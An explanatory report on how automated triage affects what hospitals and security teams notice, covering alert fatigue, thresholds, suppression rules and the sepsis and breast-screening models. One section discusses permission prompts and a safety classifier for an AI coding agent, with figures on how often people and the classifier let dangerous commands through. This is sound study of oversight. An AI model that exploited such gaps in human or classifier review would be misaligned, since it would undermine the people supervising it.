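# How AI-driven prioritization changes what organizations notice and learn

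## What happens when software decides which cases people see?

Triage means sorting cases by urgency or importance to decide which ones people examine first, which later and which never. Hospitals, security teams, banks and public agencies do it because each receives more warnings, transactions or applications than its staff can read. Many of them now leave part of the sorting to software, which may apply fixed rules, a statistical model or an agent built on a large language model. People examine the cases the software flags and soon find out how many deserved attention. They rarely examine the rest, so if the software starts to miss more cases that matter, the organization may not notice for a long time.

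### One alarm, from event to lesson

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), at the University of Illinois, has a nine-person security team responsible for thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed some 115 million network alerts that the team's monitoring software raised between 2018 and 2022. From December 2020 onward, there were about 25,000 alerts a day. An automatic blocking system dealt with 44.9% of them, which left about 13,800 a day for people. That averages roughly 1,500 alerts per person per day, assuming all nine worked every day.

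At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker connected to a database server on which one username had no password, and two minutes later downloaded three files onto it. Neither step raised an alert. The server then began contacting outside machines, 250 of them within five seconds, which matched a rule in the monitoring software and put the first alert in the queue at 03:44. About 1,100 more alerts arrived with it or over the next few hours, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine in a four-hour window. At 07:11 an analyst recognized the attack and cut the server off. An hour later the team confirmed that at least one of the files was malicious, and by evening it had closed outside access to the database service on certain servers. Forensic work on a copy of the server began only on 23 December. The team wrote a report, as it does for every successful attack, and the researchers' analysis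 of the case led to a new automatic blocking rule.

The path runs from an event to an automatic test, a queue, a human review, a written record and a changed routine. NCSA's test was a fixed rule, which an event either matches or does not. Systems based on machine learning compute a score instead. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe one at Sophos, a security company whose analysts monitor the networks of many clients. The model estimates how likely an analyst is to open an investigation into an alert, based largely on what analysts did with similar alerts recently and further back. The system flags an alert if its score is above a set threshold. It can close an alert below the threshold before any analyst sees it, and it ranks the others for review. The analysts' decisions feed back into the scores of later alerts, so a lesson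 may change the scores without anybody writing it down. An alert gets the label "benign" immediately if an analyst does not put it into an investigation.

### What people can still see

Ranking changes only the order of cases. Every case stays in the queue, and a person with enough time could read them all, but staff usually run out of time. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of 119 publications, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) measure this backlog with an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody has made a decision. Staff who work from a ranked list can at least see how many cases remain unread.

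Escalation passes a case to someone with more skill or authority. Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital system, uses it for patients whose condition may be getting worse. *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how chest patches measure heart rate, breathing rate and skin temperature for patients in about 2,700 beds. An abnormal reading puts an alert on a dashboard in a central operations room. A technician there dismisses it or passes it to a remote intensive-care nurse, who can call the bedside nurse or an emergency team. The technicians see every alert and dismiss about half, so the bedside nurse sees only those that both a technician and a remote nurse thought worth passing on. Some hospitals also escalate alerts that go unanswered for a set time. In *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital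 alerting from wearable sensors*, an unacknowledged alert went back to the ward nurse after 15 minutes and to the senior nurse after 30.

Hospitals can also change the limits that trigger alerts. Houston Methodist first set the lower limit for breathing at 11 breaths a minute, then reduced it to 8 because too many overnight alerts needed no action. It also raised the upper limit for heart rate from 115 to 120 and stopped triggering alerts on skin temperature alone. Staff reported fewer false alarms afterwards. But a patient who breathes nine times a minute no longer triggers the alert that the original limit would have produced, so the technician has no alert to review. Nguyen and colleagues leave a rigorous evaluation of patient outcomes to future work.

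Suppression is a rule that stops certain alerts from reaching people, temporarily or permanently. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) point out in *The Exclusion Ratchet* that security teams use the word for two rather different practices. In one, a platform may raise alerts and then hold them back or merge them, which leaves some trace. NCSA's software merged the alerts from an attacker who scanned many machines into one summary and dropped the list of machines. Yang and colleagues could identify the target from the alerts alone in only 52% of cases. They recovered many more from connection logs, which NCSA deletes after two years.

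The other practice is to write an exclusion into the detection rule itself, so that the excluded activity never produces an alert. One rule in Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's study detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks on Windows computers. Microsoft Defender upgrades kept triggering it, so a maintainer added an exception for machine accounts. The reasoning was sound, but the exception had no expiry date. Across nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules, the researchers counted 1,642 additions of exclusions and 304 removals. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions remain in force after three years. SigmaHQ is a shared library, not a working security team, so these rates may not hold inside any particular company, though a company that copies the rules also copies their exclusions.

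With automatic closure, the software makes the final decision about a case. Anyone with access can still find the alert in the database, but it never joins the queue, and nobody has a particular reason to look for it. At Sophos, the system closed nearly 1.9 million of about 3.1 million alerts (61%) over six months, with a reported false negative rate of 1.36%. The method assumes that analysts will treat an alert much as they treated similar ones before. That assumption may be weaker elsewhere. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that over half of another security operation's alerts from December 2025 were first-time occurrences with no precedent to help triage. The Sophos model partly addresses this problem by counting two alerts as similar even if all they share is a category, or a user or machine at the same client.

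Newer systems let language-model agents decide which alerts to close. In *REFINE* (2026), researchers at the Chinese company Baidu tune such an agent to close as many harmless alerts as it can while still catching every high-risk alert in the tuning set. This requirement is a sensible safeguard, but it can only apply to alerts whose true status is already known, so it can't cover future alerts.

### Sensitivity, precision and misses

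Suppose an organization receives 10,000 cases a month, of which 200 are serious. Its system flags 1,000 cases, including 180 of the serious ones. The total received, about 330 cases a day, is plausible for a fairly large security team. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organization at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest near 1,000, while noting that some published figures are far higher.

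| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |
| Unflagged | 20 | 8,980 | 9,000 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of all serious cases that the system flags, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. Security researchers usually call it recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that prove serious, here 180 out of 1,000, or 18%. In medicine it is called positive predictive value. A miss is a serious case that the system did not flag. The example has 20 misses a month among 9,000 unflagged cases, or one in every 450.

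Only 2% of all the cases are serious, so staff who picked 1,000 at random would expect to find about 20 serious ones. With the system, they find 180 in the same number of reviews, a precision of 18%. More than four out of five reviews still turn up nothing serious, but the increase from about 20 to 180 is a strong argument for triage software.

Some other measures make a system look better than it is. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of language-model agents for alert triage, also reports the negative predictive value, the share of dismissed alerts that are harmless. In the example, it is 8,980 out of 9,000, or 99.8%. A system that flagged nothing would still score 98% while missing all 200 serious cases. It would also create no work for the analysts, which is why the paper calls for reading workload and missed attacks together.

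The threshold sets the balance between these quantities. If a lower threshold made the system flag 2,000 cases and catch 190 serious ones, sensitivity would rise to 95% and precision would fall to 9.5%. Catching ten more serious cases would require 1,000 more reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed case causes and on how people respond to a list twice as long. People who receive many alerts that need no action tend to respond less to all of them (alert fatigue).

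Real queues are more complicated than the table, partly because someone has to decide what counts as serious. Only 1,114 of the 14.4 million NCSA alerts from the later period belonged to successful attacks, and 1,101 of those came from the November break-in. Another 27% recorded failed attacks, 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate explanation, and nobody could determine the cause of the remaining 24%. The precision of the alerts is above a quarter if failed attacks count as serious, and close to zero otherwise. Some events also never become cases. Four of the eleven successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 produced no useful network alerts and were discovered through account holders or other outside channels. The 90% in the example covers only the cases that arrive for sorting, so protection against all events, including those that never arrive, would be lower.

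### Attention as a scarce resource

An organization that could read all 10,000 cases properly would not need a threshold. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, trace the idea that limited attention shapes organizations to the 1947 work of Herbert Simon, the American social scientist and Nobel laureate in economics, which described channelling managers' attention as a key function of organizations. In a 1971 essay, Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", a remark that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) puts in context. Simon also drew a design rule from it, summarized in the online notes Garden Patch, that a good information system absorbs more information than it produces. The system in the example meets that standard because it takes in 10,000 cases and passes on 1,000, but it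 would also meet it if it selected the wrong 1,000.

In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, Ocasio (1997) turned Simon's idea into a theory of how firms behave. Attention in this theory covers the "noticing, encoding, interpreting, and focusing of time and effort" that decision-makers give to problems and possible responses. The theory has three connected parts. First, what decision-makers do depends on which issues and answers they focus on. Second, their focus depends on their situation; Ocasio cites field experiments in which how much people littered depended on what was already on the ground. Third, the situation depends on how the firm's rules, resources and relationships distribute issues among people and procedures. Triage software belongs to the third part. Even a skilled and conscientious analyst can respond only to the cases in the queue, which someone else determined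 by choosing the threshold.

*Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues, 2024), an overview that Ocasio co-wrote, stresses the quality of attention and rejects the idea that it is a fixed quantity. Quality here means whether people sustain their focus, whether they understand events in rich detail, and whether colleagues attend to the same things. On this view, a count of reviewed cases is a weak measure of what an organization has noticed, because it doesn't distinguish quick dismissals from careful readings.

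Ocasio has since explicitly added software to the theory. *Attentional Control* (2025) lists algorithms alongside institutions, organizational structures and managers as things that direct attention from above. This is a theoretical claim, not a measurement of how much algorithms matter relative to the others. It implies that changing a threshold is the same kind of organizational decision as creating a new reporting line, even if an engineer does it as routine work.

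### Three losses

What an organization notices also limits what it can learn. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe organizations as learning by "encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior". In this sense, an organization learns when experience changes its routines and shared knowledge, and those changes can last after the people who had the experience leave. At NCSA, for example, an intruder took over a user's account and ran cryptocurrency-mining programs on the center's servers. No network alert fired, and the team found out another way. The team then wrote new rules to detect such programs, and when someone later mined Bitcoin from an internal account, an alert exposed it.

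That chain can fail when the system misses a case, as it does 20 times a month in the example. The patient deteriorates or the intruder stays in the network, and people usually have this loss in mind when they ask whether triage software is safe.

The software can fail again because a missed case leaves no record. NCSA learned from the mining intrusion only because somebody noticed it outside the queue. In the 10,000-case example, the monthly figures show 1,000 reviews and 180 confirmed serious cases, but nothing distinguishes the 20 missed serious cases from the other 8,980 unreviewed ones. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when outcome data exist only for the cases someone chose to examine. The organization can calculate precision every month from the flagged cases alone, but to calculate sensitivity it would also need to know how many serious cases it missed.

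Finally, the standard of acceptable performance can move. Levitt and March report the common assumption that an organization's target follows a moving average of its past results. Suppose the team expects to confirm as many serious cases each month as it averaged over the previous three, and the number confirmed falls by two a month from 180. Once the decline is under way, each month's count is only four below the target, a gap that is easy to attribute to chance. After a year, the count is down to 156. If there are still 200 serious cases a month, the system's sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 78%, and the target has fallen too. In a related process, the normalization of deviance, a group comes to accept departures from its own standard because no disaster has followed.

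People also miss cases when no software is involved. Nurses on general wards have traditionally taken vital signs every four hours, and a patient can deteriorate between rounds without anyone knowing. At NCSA, more attacks began outside working hours than within them, but discoveries peaked between eight and ten in the morning. Ndichu and colleagues note that analysts under pressure also skim alerts by severity and skip the rest. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that experienced analysts typically detect 85–90% of real attacks, while the AI agent it tested detected 97.1% (461 of 475). The human range comes from general operational data, not from analysts working through the same cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, there is little reason to assume that people who sort by hand miss less.

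Automation makes a single decision affect more cases. An analyst's blind spot affects that analyst's cases, and a colleague on the next shift may not share it, while a threshold applies to every case at every hour. An exclusion in SigmaHQ passes to every organization that copies the rule. Automation also makes the decision before anyone has looked at the case, so nobody can later recall that something seemed odd. Where a model learns from analysts' decisions, as at Sophos, it can get new ones only on the alerts that analysts still see.

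Software can also make it easier to examine what was missed, because its thresholds, scores and exclusions can be recorded. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could count nine years of exclusions because SigmaHQ keeps every version of every rule, but no one could make a similar count of the alerts that tired analysts skipped during those years. An organization that stores the score of each unflagged case can check those cases later, if it also keeps the underlying data and gives someone time to do it.

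## Why do people stop responding to alerts?

Alert fatigue covers two problems. In overload, staff have more alerts than they have time to read, so they miss some, however accurate the alerts are. In learned discounting, people find that most alerts mean nothing and start to dismiss them even when they have time to check. Hiring more staff would relieve overload but do little about discounting, which depends on how often the alerts are right.

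### Why most alarms are false

A detector can be fairly accurate and still raise mostly false alarms, because serious events are rare. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, at three hospitals near Boston. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 hospital visits, or 3.3%. The model flagged 62% of the visits with sepsis, which comes to about 650 true alarms. It also flagged 12.4% of the 30,902 visits without sepsis (a specificity of 87.6%), which comes to about 3,830 false alarms. Only 14.5% of the flagged visits therefore involved sepsis (the model's precision), or about six false alarms for each true one.

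If *p* is the share of cases that are serious, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then

precision = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is very small, most of the alerts a filter passes on are false alarms unless *c* is extremely close to 1. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with formalizing this problem for security alerts about two decades ago. They cite NCSA, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, a million alerts contain 100 real ones. A filter with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would pass on 99 of them along with about 10,000 harmless alerts, a precision of 1%. It would need a specificity of 99.99% for even half of the alerts it passed on to be real.

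### How people learn to ignore an alarm

People who check false alarms learn what to expect from the next alarm. A common response is to answer alarms about as often as they prove right, which psychologists call "probability matching." If staff did this in the earlier example, where precision is 18%, they would examine about 180 of the 1,000 flagged cases. If nothing in the alerts helped them choose, only about 32 of those 180 would be serious. The organization would then act on 32 of its 200 serious cases, or 16%, even though the system's sensitivity is 90%.

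Matching is a poor strategy if all the alerts look alike. Each then has the same 18% chance of being a serious case, so staff should check either all of them or none, depending on whether that chance justifies the effort. In practice alerts differ, and an experienced nurse can often dismiss one after a glance at the patient's chart. The real loss should therefore be smaller than in the example, by an amount that depends on how easily people can tell true alarms from false ones.

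Overload and discounting can produce the same response rate, so the rate alone isn't enough to identify the cause. If the rate falls as people receive more alerts, while precision stays constant, that suggests overload. If it falls as a person sees more useless alerts, even though they have enough time to respond, that suggests discounting. Few studies of working hospitals or security teams record enough data to distinguish the two.

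Staff surveys partly explain why people stop responding to alerts. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports a 2022 survey of doctors in training at a Penn State hospital, where a rule-based sepsis alert popped up whenever they opened the chart of an adult patient who met its criteria. Of the 80 respondents who knew the alert, 50 complained of excessive alerts and fatigue. Among the 67 who found the alert or its companion treatment tool unhelpful, 75% said the alert fired for patients who did not have sepsis, 67% said it fired too often, and 69% said it fired for patients already on treatment. This last complaint does not fit neatly under false alarms or excessive frequency, because the alert is correct but gives the doctor no new information. Only 92 of 673 trainees replied, and those with a grievance may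 have been more likely to reply. Still, the large overlap between the answers suggests that doctors experience these problems together.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic, an American company that supplies hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. This first version did poorly in independent tests. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that it raised alerts on nearly one in five patients there, and that only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that it also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic replied that each hospital has to set its own threshold to balance misses against false alarms. The company's own analysis, described in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing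 discusses new research*, found that the model alerted on 27% fewer patients than a common older rule.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis model's alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Daily alerts across the 24 hospitals rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell 35%. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct but still more than the nurses could handle.

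Two emergency departments in Houston had a different problem with the same version in 2023. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that only 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

Epic released a redesigned version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. By August 2025, according to the company, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examined version 2 in 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the encounters. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every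 15 minutes, and all four systems had tuned it on records of their own past patients.

The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above one who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random, and 1 is perfect. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

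| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts evaluated per true case, next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Alerts evaluated per true case, next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

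MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the highest AUROC, but its precision was lower than the Oregon hospital's because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. The required scores also varied so much that a threshold copied from one hospital could give quite different results at another.

The precision figures of 13% to 26% may understate the burden on ward staff. They include only the first alert of each hospital stay, and that alert counts as correct if sepsis develops at any later time before discharge. The four-hour figures include every score above the threshold, and a score counts as correct only if sepsis follows within four hours. By that measure, staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient about to develop sepsis.

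Version 2 still did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. The researchers ran version 1 silently at the same hospitals, and at 60% sensitivity its precision was only 7% to 14%. Version 2's correct alerts came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before patients met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the site, and usually preceded the first sign that clinicians suspected it. But the study counted sepsis only in patients for whom someone ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it could not include untreated cases.

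### How often do hospital staff respond?

In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) writes that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. The paper cites *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024), but the main text of that article does not contain the figure. The article compares six scores that predict general deterioration, using patients at Yale New Haven Health, and the Epic product among them is the Deterioration Index, not the Sepsis Model.

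The number seems to come from a talk by Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven Health and a co-author of that article. According to Johnson's data in AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024), the sepsis model fired more than 140,000 times in the first ten months of 2023, and staff acknowledged 13% of the alerts. AgileMD sells eCART, the competing system that Yale adopted, and Sepsis Alliance (2024) thanks the company for supporting the webinar. The figure may well be right, since it came from someone who worked with the system. However, the recap doesn't explain what counted as acknowledgement, or whether staff distrusted the other 87% of alerts, lacked time for them, or were already treating the patients.

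A response rate near 13% may also be fairly ordinary. Ochsner Health, a Louisiana hospital group, tracked how often staff took any action after a pop-up alert, for sepsis or anything else. Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues (2023) report in *Alert to Action* that the share rose from 8.7% in March 2022 to 12.2% in September, while the number of alerts per inpatient day fell. They describe the September rate as among the top tenth of all Epic users.

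Response can be much higher when alerts are scarce. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a model that sent each nurse an average of 1.65 alerts per month. Nurses closed only about 5.9% of them without acknowledgement, and responses stayed consistent over five months. Sepsis deaths were also lower than the researchers estimated they would have been without COMPOSER. COMPOSER differs from Epic's model in design as well as alert volume, so it is unclear how much of the response was due to the small number of alerts.

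### Security operations

Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue in security operations by three quantities: the share of alerts that go uninvestigated, the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly call malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Fatigue begins when at least one of these exceeds what a team can tolerate. A team with a large backlog could meet this definition even if no analyst had learned to distrust the alerts.

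The survey bases its claim about falling accuracy on a 2022 study by Alahmadi and colleagues, in which analysts said that a steady stream of false positives made their decisions worse. These were the analysts' own perceptions, not measured error rates. The survey also cites the study on how analysts cope, including by using broad suppression rules and trusting too much in the severity labels that tools attach to alerts.

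Most of the data from security teams is about overload. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a paper from the security training organization SANS Institute, cites the institute's 2025 survey, which found that two-thirds of security operations centers (SOCs) cannot keep pace with their alerts. The paper says enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that "in many organizations" nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. The institute's online summary, which has the same title (SANS Institute, 2026), gives the same proportion but omits "in many organizations." The paper's narrower wording is safer. The summary also notes that TandemTrace sponsored the paper, and calculates that 4,500 alerts at ten minutes each would occupy almost 94 analysts for a full working day without breaks, whether or not they trusted the alerts.

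Surveys paid for by vendors disagree widely on the share of alerts that go uninvestigated. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) gives 28%, from a survey by Prophet Security. TechSpective's *Your SOC is investigating less than half its alerts every day* (2026) gives 63%, from a survey sponsored by Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security teams. In the Crogl survey, seven people on average handle 4,330 alerts a day and investigate 37% of them. Each person therefore investigates about 229 alerts a day, which leaves roughly two minutes per alert in an eight-hour day. If the averages are roughly right, many of the "investigated" alerts got only a brief look.

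### Permission requests from AI coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, was designed to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026) quotes a company figure from March 2026 that users approved 93% of the requests. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the share at 97%.

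A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and if 97% of requests should be approved, a perfectly careful user would approve 97%. A better test is to include commands that people should refuse. The website Hyrax reports that when Anthropic did this, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

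This is fairly good evidence for learned discounting. The agent waits for an answer, so no backlog builds up, and the decline follows the number of earlier prompts. But tiredness or growing trust in the agent could produce the same pattern. Fatigue within the session also can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands at the start. Some may already have had a habit of clicking "approve", and others may not have recognized the danger.

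Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual commands by reflex. That is plausible, but people also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the rates for plans and commands don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

### What the remedies take out of view

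The most direct remedy is a higher threshold. The table below continues the example of 10,000 cases a month, 200 of them serious. The first two rows use the earlier thresholds, and the third uses a hypothetical stricter one. The fourth column assumes that staff match their response rate to the alerts' precision and can't tell true alerts from false ones.

| Cases flagged | Serious cases flagged | Precision | Serious cases found if staff match | Serious cases never flagged |
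|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 190 | 9.5% | 18 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 18% | 32 | 20 |
| 400 | 140 | 35% | 49 | 60 |

If staff behave this way, they find the largest number of serious cases under the strictest threshold, even though the system misses three times as many as before. If they examine every flagged case, the same change makes them miss 40 more serious cases a month. An organization therefore needs to know how its staff respond to alerts before it can tell whether a higher threshold will help. It can find out by counting the ignored alerts, which stay in the queue. But the 60 serious cases below the threshold never enter the queue, and their number grows each time the organization raises the threshold.

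The comparison at Yale shows how large this trade-off is with real patients. At a threshold of 41, Epic's Deterioration Index would have raised alerts in 121,471 of 362,926 hospital stays and caught 82% of the patients who died on a ward or went from a ward to intensive care. Raising the threshold to 54 would have reduced the number of stays with alerts to 37,996, but also the share of those patients caught to 54%. A better model can reduce the trade-off. At its own high threshold, eCART would have alerted in 46,682 stays and caught 76%, according to Edelson and colleagues. Edelson co-founded the company that sells eCART.

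Silencing stops repeat alerts about the same patient for a set time without changing the threshold. At Ochsner, doctors turned off a patient's alert for 24 hours by answering that the patient did not have sepsis or was already receiving adequate treatment. This spares staff from repeating an answer they have just given, but the patient's condition can change while the alert is off.

In the four-system validation, Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further alerts for eight hours after each one. The rule substantially reduced the number of alerts at every site, but staff would still have had to evaluate many alerts for each true case. The simulation did not show which alerts the rule had removed.

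In the Boston study, Tuttle and colleagues checked hour by hour whether the model's recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, and found an AUROC of 0.62. When they muted alerts for eight hours after each one, it fell to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. They think this probably happened because patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, which silences the later alert that would have come near the onset. They tested one hospital network and a version of the model without local tuning, so the drop may be smaller elsewhere. The model was also running silently, so staff did not see its alerts. If they had, the first alert might have led a nurse to watch the patient more closely, making the missing second one less harmful.

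Suppression rules can last much longer than a silence. A team that never reads low-severity alerts has, in effect, suppressed them without writing a rule. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* reports, from the security company's own data, that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts labeled low-severity or informational. It estimates that an organization with 450,000 alerts a year has about 50 real threats that nobody investigates. The other 99% or so of confirmed incidents began with a higher label, so severity is a sensible guide to what people should read first, but a poor reason to ignore the rest.

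AI screening puts another model between the alerts and the staff. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of security operations centers already use AI tools, although only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Ndichu and colleagues recommend that researchers compare screening filters at a fixed rate of missed attacks, test them on data collected after their training data, and report whether they get worse over time. Without these checks, a filter that halves the queue may have done so by discarding attacks.

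Claude Code's auto mode applies the same remedy to permission requests, using a classifier to decide which commands to block. In Anthropic's test, the classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and let 116 through, while the human testers approved 910. The classifier's performance did not decline in long sessions. On these figures it is far safer than a tired user, and Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. But users who no longer receive the requests cannot refuse the dangerous commands that the classifier allows.

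## Does automated triage catch more of what matters?

Hiding cases from staff can be worthwhile if the organization then finds more of the serious ones. Some of the best evidence that this can happen comes from breast screening, where researchers ran a large randomized trial and also counted the cancers that screening missed.

### Breast screening

In Sweden's national screening program, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,915 women either to this double reading or to screening in which software scored each exam's risk. Exams with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist and high-risk exams went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read. *Over-detection and over-surveillance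 in breast screening* reports that about 90% of exams went to a single reader.

With the software, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* adds that reading workload fell 44.2% and false positives did not rise significantly.

The extra cancers found might be slow-growing, so a higher detection rate does not prove that fewer dangerous cancers are missed. Screening programs therefore track interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next appointment. Their rate was 12% lower in the trial's software group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. The trial was designed to test whether the software made screening worse, and the difference was too small to prove an improvement.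 Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with the software, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

A radiologist still read every exam, so the trial supports giving unflagged cases less attention but not skipping them. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a 2023 study of past exams, calculated what would happen if radiologists never saw exams that scored 5 or less out of 10. In a sample with an unusually high number of cancers, this rule would have removed 54% of the exams, including those for 15 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found (1.6%) and 74 of the 305 interval cancers (24.3%). Including the interval cancers raises the loss from 1.6% to 7.1%. Radiologists had missed those 74 cancers at screening anyway, so the rule would not have left these women worse off, but it would have removed any chance that a reader with better tools would catch the cancers.

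Results from routine screening are also encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens after the program introduced AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. Neither program randomly assigned women, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

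### Patients who deteriorate in hospital

Hospital alarms can help flagged patients while drawing staff away from the others. Counting deaths among all the patients on a ward is one way to capture both effects. NEJM Journal Watch summarizes a trial that did this in 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions. Researchers randomly chose which units used an early warning system based on nurses' notes. In those units 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. This 42% relative reduction is large for a warning system, which is a good reason to repeat the trial.

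The system appears to be CONCERN, whose protocol is *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. It looks for patterns in the notes that suggest nurses are already watching a patient more closely. Because it picks up concern that nurses have begun to feel, it might work less well if they came to rely on it and watched patients less closely.

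An older British study, *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017), also counted every patient. It tested monitors that sent abnormal vital signs to a rapid response team, the specialists who go to the bedside when a patient gets worse. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). The study compared the same wards before and after the change, so other improvements in care may have contributed.

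RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, built a similar link using Epic's Deterioration Index. A score above 60 sends an alert directly to the rapid response team's phones, unless the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care or has triggered a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

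Thomas Nahass, an intensive care physician, and colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the share of these patients seen by the rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5% after the AI tool's rollout, and deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death fell by about 24% before adjustment for risk and 18% after it, so part of the raw improvement probably came from differences between the earlier and later patients. The researchers attribute the benefit to staff training, greater awareness, alerts and automatic calls to the team, all working together.

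These death rates cover only high-risk patients, so they exclude anyone who died without ever scoring above 60. Such patients may be common. In the Yale comparison, even a threshold of 54 missed nearly half of the patients who died on a ward or moved to intensive care. The reported figures also do not show whether the extra calls made the team slower to reach other patients.

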